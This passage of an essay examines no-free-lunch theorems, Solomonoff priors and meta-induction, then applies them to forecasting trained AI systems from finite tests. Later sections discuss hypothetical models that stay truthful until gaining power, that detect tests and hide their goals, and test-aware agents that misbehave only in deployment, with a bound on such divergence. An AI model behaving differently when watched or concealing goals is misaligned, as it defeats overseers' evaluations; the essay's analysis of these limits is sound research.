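All of these guarantees assume that the examples and the future inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg notes that this is already a kind of uniformity assumption. It can be reasonable for a particular source of data, but the guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that empirical risk minimisation is therefore biased whatever hypothesis class it is given, because it assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that this could be called a bias, but they attribute it to how the problem is set up. When the draws are independent and identically distributed, we can prove that trusting the evidence is the better policy.

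The choice of model is a larger gap. No theorem shows which hypotheses belong in the class, and a sceptic can ask for a justification of any choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and their slides on the paper include the caveat that they have not solved Hume's problem. They point out that the regress of justifications soon leads outside machine learning, because people mostly didn't arrive at their assumptions by running a learning algorithm. The ordinary problem of induction remains, but the no-free-lunch theorems have not made it worse.

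Sterkenburg later defended this position by appealing to a pragmatist tradition that includes Charles Peirce, Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen. On their view, inquiry always begins with beliefs that nobody doubts at the time, and writing down a question about such a belief does not by itself create real doubt. The interesting problem is how to improve on those beliefs when new data arrive. A model-relative guarantee helps with that problem because we can use it to choose a method once we have stated our assumptions. Someone who has to make a forecast can reasonably proceed this way, although doing so doesn't refute the sceptic.

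Justifying a learning method this way requires the model to express something that people believe, and Sterkenburg concedes that practice often falls short of this. In deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers called weights, developers try different designs and settings until one works, largely without understanding the designs' inductive biases.

Neural networks also make it hard to separate the method from the model. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on small batches of examples, often until no training errors remain. It is therefore a form of empirical risk minimisation, with *F* as the set of all functions that the network can compute. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this set typically includes an approximation to almost any continuous function, so it is far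 too large for the bound to be useful and doesn't represent anyone's assumptions. There may be billions of weight settings that make no training errors, and they can behave very differently on new inputs. Which one training reaches depends on the details of the procedure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that deep learning has "no crisp separation between inductive bias and learning algorithm".

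Sterkenburg has not closed this gap since. In his 2026 paper, he does not say how far his argument covers common techniques such as early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data completely. He also defers discussion of the fact that very large networks can learn well without any explicit preference for simpler functions.

Practitioners usually justify a trained network by testing it on examples held out of training. The finished network is a single fixed hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, however it was trained. If it is wrong on 5% of 10,000 fresh test examples, we can be 95% confident that its risk is below 6.3%. Like the result from 299 tests without a failure, this bound covers only inputs from the same source, but it doesn't require us to know the class or the prior.

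## Simplicity and meta-induction as general answers

The guarantees in the previous section start from a model chosen for the specific problem. Two well-known proposals are meant to avoid that choice. Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses the same *simplicity prior* for every problem, giving more probability to sequences or functions with shorter descriptions. Schurz's *meta-induction* uses no prior and weights each available predictor by its past success.

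### Simplicity as program length

To compare the lengths of descriptions, we need a language to write them in. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. A sequence of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

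Few sequences are simple. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> sequences of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−9</sup> programs of at most *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more. A uniform prior therefore puts almost all of its probability on sequences with almost no pattern.

The *Solomonoff prior* favours the exceptions. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines it as the probability that the machine's output starts with a given sequence when fair coin tosses supply the program. A particular program *p* with ℓ(*p*) bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, so the prior probability of a sequence *x* is

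M(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>,

where the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with *x*, leaving out any that merely extend another program on the list.

Suppose ten bowls of oatmeal have all been tasty. Suppose the shortest program for "always tasty" is 20 bits long, and the shortest program for "tasty ten times, then always disgusting" is 30. If we ignore all other programs, the odds that the eleventh bowl is tasty are 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

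This prior also limits the number of bad forecasts. If a 20-bit program prints the kitchen's true record, every beginning of that record has a prior probability of at least 2<sup>−20</sup>, so the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to the actual entries never falls below 2<sup>−20</sup>. Each time the predictor gives the actual entry a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the record is.

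### Lattimore and Hutter's free lunch

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that the no-free-lunch theorems fail under such a prior. In their setting, the inputs are all strings of *n* bits, and the training data label all but *k* of them. They prove that if *k* is fixed and *n* is large enough, some algorithm has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2.

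If every label in the training data is 1, their algorithm predicts 1 for the missing inputs. Otherwise it gives all of them whichever single label has the lower expected error, so it does no worse than a coin toss. In the proof, the algorithm's advantage comes from a single target, the function that labels every input 1. That function's probability stays above a fixed amount as *n* grows, because the program that prints 1s forever stays the same length. A program for a rival function that labels all the training inputs 1 but some missing input 0 has to specify where the exception is, and the total probability of all such rivals shrinks towards zero.

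Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result "extremely weak". If the program that prints 1s is 20 bits long, the proof guarantees an expected error only about one part in two million below 1/2.

Their second theorem is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest function that agrees with all the training labels. If a random process selects a small share of the inputs for training, and the list of inputs is itself simple, the learner's error rate on the other inputs is at most roughly

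2 × (complexity of the target) / (number of training labels).

With a target of 100 bits and 10,000 labels, the bound is 2%. But this simplified formula leaves out several constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 each. Two constants of 500 would raise the bound by as much as ten percentage points. With only 1,000 labels, they would make it worse than a coin toss.

Random selection of the training inputs is essential, as one of their examples shows. There are sixteen inputs, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If the training data contain only the eight inputs that begin with 0, every training label is 0, and the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0". The learner then gets the other eight inputs wrong, even though the target is very simple. If the training inputs had been chosen by coin toss, the learner would very likely have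 found the right function. Tested conditions often resemble the first case, because untested inputs differ systematically from tested ones.

### Which machine?

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints only 0s is shorter than one that prints ten 0s followed by 1s, because the second program has to count. In a language with a basic command for the switch, the second program could be shorter. If changing the machine swapped the 20-bit and 30-bit program lengths in the oatmeal example, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 that the eleventh bowl is disgusting. Goodman made the same point about English with "green" and "grue".

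Defenders of the theory answer with the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if we add a translator, so the complexities of a sequence on two given machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every sequence. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a record with millions of entries, but it matters a great deal for ten bowls, since 100 bits can change a probability by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. Sterkenburg adds that the theorem applies when we fix the two machines first and then consider longer and longer sequences. If we start with a particular sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like.

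Neth explains that different Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, and accepts for the sake of argument that this makes them objective in some sense. But this eventual agreement gives no reason to expect the eleventh bowl to be tasty, because both programs fit the first ten bowls perfectly.

### Approximating what no program can compute

No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior. To find the shortest program that prints a sequence, we would have to know whether shorter programs that are still running will ever print it, and no general method can determine this. Putnam's diagonal argument also rules out a computable predictor that can learn every computable pattern.

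The usual reply is to approximate, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time and using the shortest program found so far. Neth argues that defenders can't combine this reply with the appeal to long-run agreement. By Putnam's argument, any computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior rules out something another allows, the second must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data. Defenders could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would be the kind of substantive assumption about the world that the theory was meant to avoid.

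Sterkenburg goes further and argues that the advice to approximate is almost empty. We can make any computable predictor count as an approximation by choosing a suitable universal machine and time limit. A rule that predicts that every run of tasty bowls will end tomorrow would qualify just as Laplace's rule does.

### Is the preference for simplicity arbitrary?

Lattimore and Hutter concede that assuming simplicity "still represents a bias", but they call the bias universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly holds that general learning only requires assuming that there is some structure, not which kind. But the gruesome machines show that this neutrality depends on the choice of language. A machine with a built-in command for switching after ten days favours that kind of structure over others.

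Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity is what makes the predictor work. The proof that it learns every computable pattern relies only on the predictor giving each pattern positive weight, so it doesn't show that simple hypotheses deserve more weight than complex ones. The same priors can also be defined without using coin tosses to generate programs, and then their link with short descriptions is no longer obvious.

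Lattimore and Hutter note that scientists find a simple hypothesis that fits the data predicts better than one that merely lists the data. This is a good reason to prefer simplicity, but it comes from past inquiry and supports simplicity in the languages scientists actually use. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that neural networks favour simple functions. If so, that is evidence about one kind of learner rather than a proof that simple functions are more often true.

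### Following the predictors that have done well

Solomonoff's predictor can also be described as a weighted average of infinitely many predictors, in which successful predictors gain weight. Meta-induction applies the same idea to a finite list of predictors that someone can consult.

Schurz developed meta-induction from an argument by Hans Reichenbach, who tried to show that induction is the best we can do, without claiming that it will succeed. But a clairvoyant might do better. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, answers that if a clairvoyant has a better record and we can see her predictions, we should follow them. He therefore applies induction to methods rather than directly to events.

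Copying the predictor with the best record doesn't always work. Suppose predictor A is right only on even days and predictor B only on odd days, and we follow A when they are tied. On day 1 we follow A, which is wrong. B now leads, so on day 2 we follow B, which is also wrong. The two are then tied again, and the pattern repeats. We are wrong every day, although each predictor is right half the time.

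Schurz therefore recommends a weighted average. Each predictor gives a number between 0 and 1, and receives a score of 1 minus its loss, which also lies between 0 and 1. After *n* rounds with *m* predictors, the weight of a predictor with total score *S* is

exp(*ηS*), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

Suppose the cook has been right seven times after nine bowls and a neighbour four times. Then *η* is about 0.745, and the cook's weight is exp(0.745 × 3) times the neighbour's, or about 9.3 times. If the cook predicts that the tenth bowl will be tasty (1) and the neighbour predicts that it will not (0), the forecast is 9.3/10.3, or about 0.90.

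*Regret* is the amount by which the forecaster's score falls short of the best predictor's. Drawing on results by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, Schurz states that for every possible sequence of events, and any convex loss function,

average regret per round ≤ 1.77 √(ln *m* / *n*).

A loss function is convex if the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The absolute difference and the squared difference are both convex.

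With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 1.77 × √(2.303/1,000), or about 0.085. If the best of the ten has an average score of 0.90, the forecaster's average is at least 0.815. The table gives the bound for other cases.

| Rounds | 10 predictors | 1,000 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 4.65 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.465 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

The proof is short if we know the number of rounds in advance and keep *η* fixed. Let *L* be the forecaster's total loss and *L*<sub>best</sub> the best predictor's. Give each predictor a weight of exp(−*η* × its total loss), which leads to the same averages as weighting by score. The weights add up to *m* at the start, and at the end to at least exp(−*ηL*<sub>best</sub>), the best predictor's own weight. Hoeffding's inequality and convexity imply that in a round where the forecaster loses ℓ, the sum is multiplied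 by at most exp(−*η*ℓ + *η*<sup>2</sup>/8). Putting these facts together,

exp(−*ηL*<sub>best</sub>) ≤ *m* exp(−*ηL* + *η*<sup>2</sup>*n*/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*L* − *L*<sub>best</sub> ≤ ln *m*/*η* + *ηn*/8.

The best choice of *η* makes the right-hand side √(*n* ln *m*/2), or √(ln *m*/(2*n*)) per round. This is the same expression as in the bound for minimising training errors, but here the events need not be independent draws from one distribution, or even random. Schurz's bound has a larger constant because it allows for the number of rounds being unknown in advance.

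Schurz uses this result to justify ordinary induction in two steps. First, the mathematics supports meta-induction without any assumption about the world. Second, we know from experience that scientific induction has a better record than astrology or divination, so meta-induction gives us a reason to go on favouring it. He says the argument is not circular, because the first step doesn't rely on induction.

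Goodman's riddle is a problem for the second step. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that a predictor which agrees with induction until today and reverses tomorrow has exactly the same record as induction. If the list contains only these two, they have equal weights, and tomorrow's forecast is 1/2. Schurz replies that nobody uses such predictors. He adds that a version of meta-induction can do nearly as well as any predictor that switches between the methods on the list, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This protects the long-run average but doesn't settle tomorrow's forecast. His first reply settles the forecast by leaving the reversing predictor off the list, but the track records don't support that choice.

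### The exchange between Wolpert and Schurz

Wolpert accepts the mathematics of regret and points out that it needs no probability distribution over events, but he disputes what it justifies. A regret bound describes how the errors of different algorithms are correlated, while the no-free-lunch theorems compare only their average errors. Meta-induction never does much worse than a predictor on its list and may do much better, but they can all still have the same average error. He therefore classes meta-induction with the head-to-head minimax distinctions, which conventional Bayesian decision theory ignores.

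Under the uniform prior, each of ten unrelated rules is right on about half of 1,000 days, and the luckiest of them on about 52%. Meta-induction has an expected score of exactly one half, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. It still easily satisfies a bound of 0.085, because knowing the best rule in advance would have raised the score by only about 0.02.

Wolpert also thinks the guarantee is weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation. In the magnet argument described earlier, he claims that Schurz relies on a uniform prior over frequencies.

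Schurz denies that last claim. He writes that he never favors the frequency-uniform prior, and that its supporters mean it as a degree of belief before any evidence, not as a physical claim about magnets. He is right that meta-induction doesn't depend on it, since the proof above uses no prior. He responds that Wolpert's own theorems rely on a uniform prior over sequences, even in the version that averages over priors.

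Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about anti-cross-validation. Wolpert argues that because some priors favour it, no method is guaranteed to succeed whenever some method does. Schurz agrees that such priors exist, but he claims only that meta-induction is *access-optimal*, meaning that in the long run it does nearly as well as any method whose predictions and record the forecaster can see. If anti-cross-validation is one of those methods and keeps succeeding, meta-induction will eventually follow it.

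Wolpert and Schurz each concede important points. Wolpert grants that there are free lunches, that some forms of meta-induction have them, and that whether they should guide our predictions is "a nuanced topic". Schurz grants that no argument made in advance of experience can show that induction is reliable, that meta-induction can't succeed without competent predictors to draw on, and that it is harder to defend in the short run. He also accepts that, for yes-or-no events with a linear loss, meta-induction has the same average short-run regret under the uniform prior as every other method.

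Schurz argues that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. There are uncountably many such worlds, and he argues that we shouldn't rule them out in advance. That is a good reason not to adopt the uniform prior, but the number of such worlds doesn't show that ours is likely to be one.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a solution to Hume's problem has to accomplish. Someone who expects one of ten forecasters to be good, without knowing which, has an excellent reason to use the weighted average, but the regret bound gives no reason to expect that any of them is good.

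### Forecasting one untested case

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a system will do in a single new situation. The Solomonoff prior would give a probability if anyone could compute it, but only after the evaluator had chosen a machine. The limit of 20 bad forecasts doesn't help either. As Lattimore and Hutter note, such results don't indicate when the errors will occur, so the next case could be one of the 20.

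A regret bound has the same gap. With ten predictors, the bound is uninformative before the eighth round, because until then it exceeds 1, the largest possible regret. Even after many rounds, it doesn't limit the error on the next case. Suppose all ten predictors correctly forecast safe behaviour in 1,000 tests, then forecast it again in the first new situation, where the system fails. The weighted average of their forecasts is also wrong, but its regret is still zero because no predictor did better.

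The bound also requires all losses to be on one scale from 0 to 1. If calling a dangerous case safe is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the first error has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0.001. A regret of 0.085 per round over 1,000 rounds then allows the forecaster to make nearly 85 more of the dangerous errors than the best predictor. The forecaster can also adjust its weights only after learning each forecast's outcome, but an evaluator must decide before the system enters the new situation, when those outcomes are not yet known.

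## Whether the theorems bind someone forecasting a trained system

An evaluator is also a learner. The unknown function is the trained system, the training data are the test results, and the unseen inputs are the conditions nobody has tested. So the no-free-lunch theorems apply to evaluators as well as to the systems they test, and they seem to support a sceptical argument:

1. An evaluator has observed a system in only finitely many conditions.
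2. Many possible behaviours agree in all of those conditions and differ elsewhere.
3. Nothing the evaluator knows favours one of these behaviours over another.
4. If nothing favours one over another, no forecast about an untested condition is better supported than the opposite forecast.

Therefore no forecast about an untested condition is better supported than its opposite.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of almost any real system. Premise 2 also has some empirical support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only once people use a system. Premise 4 is hard to reject too, because for every behaviour that is safe in an untested condition, there is another that differs from it only in that condition.

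The theorems don't establish the remaining premise, premise 3, because they don't establish what an evaluator knows. The averaged theorems assume a uniform prior, and the worst-case theorems show only that every forecasting method fails for some possible system.

### Infinitely many rival rules

The philosopher Arvan (2025) makes nearly the whole argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which summarises for general readers a paper he published in *AI & Society*. He thinks the number of functions a language model might have learned is effectively infinite, because it can receive an unlimited variety of prompts in an unlimited variety of situations. Researchers can observe only a tiny part of this variety, whether they watch the model's outputs or study its internal workings.

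He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. (That date has passed, but the argument works with any later one.) Both rules fit all the data available before then, so he concludes that no research can tell us which one the model has learned until it is too late. He thinks we can make AI systems behave acceptably only by the means we use with people, such as policing and social incentives.

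This is Goodman's riddle with "truthful" in place of "green". We can't *prove* which rule the model has learned, but we can't prove that a bridge will still be standing tomorrow either. The stronger conclusion, that we can't have good reason to believe one rule rather than the other, needs premise 3. The example shows that past behaviour doesn't favour either rule, but we might know something else that does.

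The journal paper also makes a stronger claim, that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence we have. Arvan reasons that for every aligned function, infinitely many misaligned ones behave the same way up to some moment. But infinitely many functions can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1, so we can't tell how probable the misaligned ones are by counting them.

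Suppose we give a prior probability of 1/2 to the rule that a model is "always truthful", 1/4 to "starts lying in year 1", 1/8 to "starts lying in year 2", and so on. After ten truthful years, infinitely many of the lying rules still fit the data, but their total prior probability is only 1/2,048. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 that the model is always truthful. We could reverse this forecast by giving most of the prior probability to "starts lying in year 11". Counting the rules doesn't help us choose between the two weightings.

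The same count would make it nearly certain that gravity will stop working some day, since in infinitely many theories it works only until some future year. A defender of the argument could answer that simple explanations tend to be correct about nature, whereas training can produce complicated behaviour that nobody intended. This may be true, but if we know enough about training to say so, we know something that could favour one behaviour over another, contrary to premise 3.

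Arvan makes general claims of this sort himself. He writes that language models detect when people are testing them and learn to reason strategically, and he infers that a misaligned model would probably hide its goals until it could do harm. That inference could be good, but it is a forecast of behavior beyond the tests.

### Eight conditions and three priors

Suppose a system can face only eight conditions, and it is either safe or unsafe in each. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible behaviours. An evaluator tests six of the conditions and finds the system safe in all of them. Four of the 256 behaviours still fit the results, and only one of those is safe in both untested conditions.

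Under a uniform prior, the probability that the system is safe in both untested situations is 25%. If the evaluator instead gives half of the prior probability to "always safe" and divides the rest equally among the other 255 behaviours, "always safe" starts out 255 times as probable as each of the others. Three of those others also fit the test results, so after the tests the probability of "always safe" is 255/258, or 98.8%.

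A suspicious evaluator might give that half to "safe only where tested", which is unsafe in both untested conditions. "Always safe" then gets one of the small shares, and its probability after the tests is 1/258, or 0.4%. The table gives the probability that the system is safe in both untested conditions.

| Prior | Before any test | After six safe results |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% |
| Half on "always safe" | 62.4% | 98.8% |
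| Half on "safe only where tested" | 12.5% | 0.4% |

The test results are the same in every row. They don't affect the first evaluator's forecast, they reassure the second, and they alarm the third, who expected a system of this kind to pass.

The uniform prior amounts to a strong opinion. It gives a system with 20 untested conditions less than a one-in-a-million chance of being safe in all of them. Someone who infers from the theorems that a system will almost certainly fail somewhere is using the uniform prior as a belief about that system, and would need a reason to hold it.

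The third prior also needs a reason. There are 28 ways to be safe in exactly six of eight conditions, and this evaluator singled out the one where the six safe conditions are the six tested. That could be sensible if, say, the two untested conditions were hard to reproduce and so were missing from the training data too.

Without a reason like that, the evaluator can protect against an unlucky choice of tests by choosing the six conditions at random. A system that is unsafe in some fixed pair of conditions then passes only if the random choice omits both, which has a probability of 1/28. If "always safe" and "unsafe in exactly two conditions" were equally probable at the start, six safe results raise the probability of "always safe" to 28/29, or 96.6%. Random choice doesn't protect against a system that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, and the evaluator can't use it if some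 conditions are impossible to test.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a larger case, in which an AI might write code with security flaws. The evaluator starts with even odds that the AI is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned AI would misbehave independently with 1% probability on each input. After about a thousand tests without misbehaviour, the odds of misalignment are below 1 in 20,000.

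But if a misaligned AI would never misbehave in a test, the odds stay even no matter how many tests are run. So the reassuring figure depends on the assumed 1%. The paper calls this safety case naive because it treats the AI's strategy as fixed, but adds that stating the assumption so precisely makes it easier to criticise.

### What an evaluator knows besides the test results

Hume observed that nothing visible in a loaf reveals what makes it nourishing. An evaluator of a trained system is often in a better position than someone predicting nature, because the system came from a known process and the evaluator can inspect its weights and run a copy on new inputs before anyone relies on it.

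Knowledge of the process that produced a system can support a forecast about untested conditions. People used what they knew about the training data to forecast that models would count four legs on a five-legged dog. Such knowledge can also show that two safety claims with similar test results differ in strength. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the examples of an updated model whose predecessors ran without trouble and a new model that people consider safe because it does as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The inference about the new model seems weaker, because different companies may have reached similar scores by very different training, whereas successive versions of one model usually share much of their training.

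Inspection can in principle establish more than any number of tests. In 1994 Intel recalled its Pentium processors because they gave wrong answers to some divisions. Nobody could test every pair of numbers a chip can divide, but engineers can now use *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification. The proof covers untested numbers without assuming that they resemble the tested ones, though it still assumes that the finished chip matches the design. So the fact that tests are finite doesn't mean we know nothing about the untested cases.

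Neural networks are much harder to verify. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that people understand the behaviour of large networks mainly by running them on huge numbers of examples, and it questions whether people can count on formal proofs of even the most basic facts about tiny networks. It proposes a formal kind of *heuristic argument*, whose conclusions further arguments could overturn, in the hope that finding such arguments might be easier than either proof or human understanding.

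Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that we need to know how a system works as a whole to anticipate what it will do in unexplored contexts, and that explanations tailored to particular contexts don't usually add up to that knowledge. This seems right for the two oatmeal rules. An explanation of why the system recommended one hot bowl might mention only its heat, but someone who understood the whole rule would know whether smell also matters.

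Researchers disagree about how much of this understanding is available. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) reports that simple methods have already found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, so some understanding is possible, but it concedes that the amount we need for safety may be out of reach. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look inside models for states like beliefs or intentions are too fragile to give us the results we need, and that interpretability should rest on behaviour instead. If they are right, an evaluator has to rely mostly on a model's behaviour to judge its intentions.

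Running the system on new inputs is the most straightforward of the three. If an evaluator can't tell whether a system has learned "tasty if hot" or "tasty if hot and not reeking", they can find out by testing it on one hot, reeking bowl. An evaluator who can describe a worrying alternative can often create the conditions that would reveal it. Such tests can rule out the alternatives the evaluator has most reason to take seriously, though not every alternative.

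### Whether this knowledge escapes the theorems

The sceptic can reply that our knowledge of training is also inductive, because it comes from experience with other systems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves a theorem to this effect. It treats a series of learning problems as one larger problem, in which each input is a problem's number in the series and each output is a whole function. The ordinary counting argument then applies to the series.

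Suppose an evaluator has observed 100 earlier systems behave safely in all eight conditions. If every possible series of behaviours is equally probable, the next system is still equally likely to have any of the 256 behaviours. If it is then safe in six conditions, the probability that it is safe in both of the others is still 25%.

Selecting systems by their test results doesn't help either. If a developer draws systems at random from the 256 possible behaviours and discards each one that fails any of the six tests, finding one that passes will take 64 attempts on average, and that system will still have a 25% chance of being safe in both untested conditions. The paper makes the same point about people who try random hypotheses until one does well on a set of held-out examples. It concludes that past experience can't be the ultimate justification for an inductive bias.

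This reply is correct, but like Hume's regress it applies equally to everything else we know from experience. To show that forecasts about trained systems are especially doubtful, the sceptic has to show that we understand training less well than other things we make forecasts about, such as bridges. That may well be true, but it has to be shown from evidence rather than from the no-free-lunch theorems.

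The paper proposes favouring patterns that a short program could produce using all the information we already have. By that standard, whether "safe only where tested" is a far-fetched hypothesis depends on the tests. If the evaluator tested a thousand unrelated conditions, a program for this behaviour would usually have to list them. But if every test had some obvious feature in common, a very short program could produce the behaviour by checking for that feature.

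A stronger reply is that tests cannot reproduce some conditions. Arvan points out that no language model has ever had power over humanity. Developers can have a model control a simulated power grid, but they have to assume that it would treat a real one the same way.

Some other gaps in testing are fairly simple to close. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, and a customer who drives only in a snowy region. Suppose one test drive in 1,000 is snowy and the car fails whenever it snows. It then has a 61% chance of completing 500 test drives without a failure, but it will fail on nearly every one of the customer's trips. The evaluator can close this gap by testing the car somewhere snowy.

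With the power grid, the evaluator has to rely on the simulation, similar cases and whatever is known about how the system works. A forecast from such evidence can be quite uncertain. This uncertainty arises in any attempt to predict something without precedent, and it doesn't depend on assuming a uniform prior.

### The razor

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI researcher, draws a more modest lesson from the theorems, which he calls the No Free Lunch Razor. Any explanation of why a learner generalises well must include the assumptions about the world under which the learner does so. An explanation without such assumptions would apply equally to completely random problems, where the theorems imply that no learner beats any other.

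His example is the claim that neural networks learn well because they are *universal approximators*, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Many other methods have this property, but not all of them learn well in practice. The claim also doesn't mention which functions people use the networks to learn, so it must be wrong or incomplete.

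A forecast about a trained system must also state the assumption that links its evidence to its conclusion. "It passed 10,000 tests, so it will be safe in use" fails because it doesn't say how the tests relate to the use. It would meet the requirement if it added that the test inputs came from the same source as the inputs in use, which other people can check. The sceptic's argument also fails if it goes directly from "many unsafe behaviours fit the data" to "the system is probably unsafe", because it gives no reason for weighting the behaviours equally.

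Garriga-Alonso also warns that the theorems don't show that learning human values is impossible, or even difficult. They do rule out an algorithm that makes no assumptions about human values, yet learns them from examples and then always extrapolates them correctly, or at least always detects when it can't. But they rule out image classification without assumptions in the same way, and computers classify images well. The theorems show only that nobody can give a good argument that a method for learning human values works without saying what it assumes.

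### Preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal

The objections to the uniform prior apply only to results that use one. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result that doesn't, about inferring what an agent wants from what it does. They describe an agent by a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner may be irrational in any way.

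Someone who orders oatmeal every morning might love it and choose what she loves, hate it and choose what she hates most, or have no preferences and order it out of habit. All three descriptions fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. So even someone who knew what she would do in every situation couldn't deduce what she wants.

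Preferring simple descriptions doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that odd descriptions like those in the oatmeal example (an agent that perfectly pursues its reward, one that perfectly avoids it, and one with no preferences) are nearly as simple as the simplest description that fits. They argue that the description most people would accept, with realistic preferences and mistakes, is probably a good deal more complicated. To find it, we need assumptions about which of the agent's choices are mistakes, and we can't get those from its behaviour.

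This result assumes that the agent's behaviour is already known, and all the rival descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. So it doesn't limit an evaluator who wants to know only what a system will do. It matters when a forecast depends on what the system wants. For example, if the oatmeal eater became better at getting what she wants, she would keep ordering oatmeal if she loves it, but stop if she hates it.

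### Tests that can't single out one disposition

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests can identify a system's underlying disposition, meaning how it would act in every possible situation. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The dispositions under consideration include some that depend on clues about whether a test is taking place.
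- Two of the dispositions produce the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the evaluator can't use the test results to tell the two dispositions apart.

The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluator does and how the system responds. The two dispositions respond identically to everything in the tests, so each possible record is as probable under one as under the other. Repeating the tests therefore doesn't help the evaluator tell them apart.

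Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 runs of each kind, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and the other in 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.381%.

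The theorem is correct but fairly weak, because its third assumption already supplies two dispositions that the tests can't distinguish. Santos-Grueiro doesn't present it as a universal impossibility result, and notes that it applies when no inductive bias or other constraint fixes the behaviour outside the tests. The theorem also doesn't establish how probable either disposition is, and we may have excellent reasons from outside the tests to prefer one. In the eight-condition example, the tests can't distinguish "always safe" from "safe only where tested", but an evaluator with the second prior still has good grounds, given that prior, to be 98.8% confident in "always safe".

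A further result limits how much the system's behaviour can change between testing and use. Any change has to be a response to something that the system can observe. Let *I* be the amount of information, measured with natural logarithms, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test, if tests and real uses are equally likely. Then

change in behaviour ≤ √(2*I*),

where the change is the largest difference, for any kind of action, between its probability in tests and its probability in use.

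Suppose the only clue to whether a system is being tested is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real uses. *I* is then about 0.005, so any kind of action can be at most about 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. This is reassuring for an evaluator whose tests closely resemble real use.

But the system's observations include its inputs, so snow counts as a clue for the self-driving car even if the car doesn't recognise that it is in a test. When the inputs in use are very different from the test inputs, *I* is large and the bound allows almost any change in behaviour, so it helps least with the hardest forecasts.

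### Mistake bounds that are hard to compute

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a language model will make on requests it should refuse or handle carefully. They use online learning, a branch of learning theory in which a learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction.

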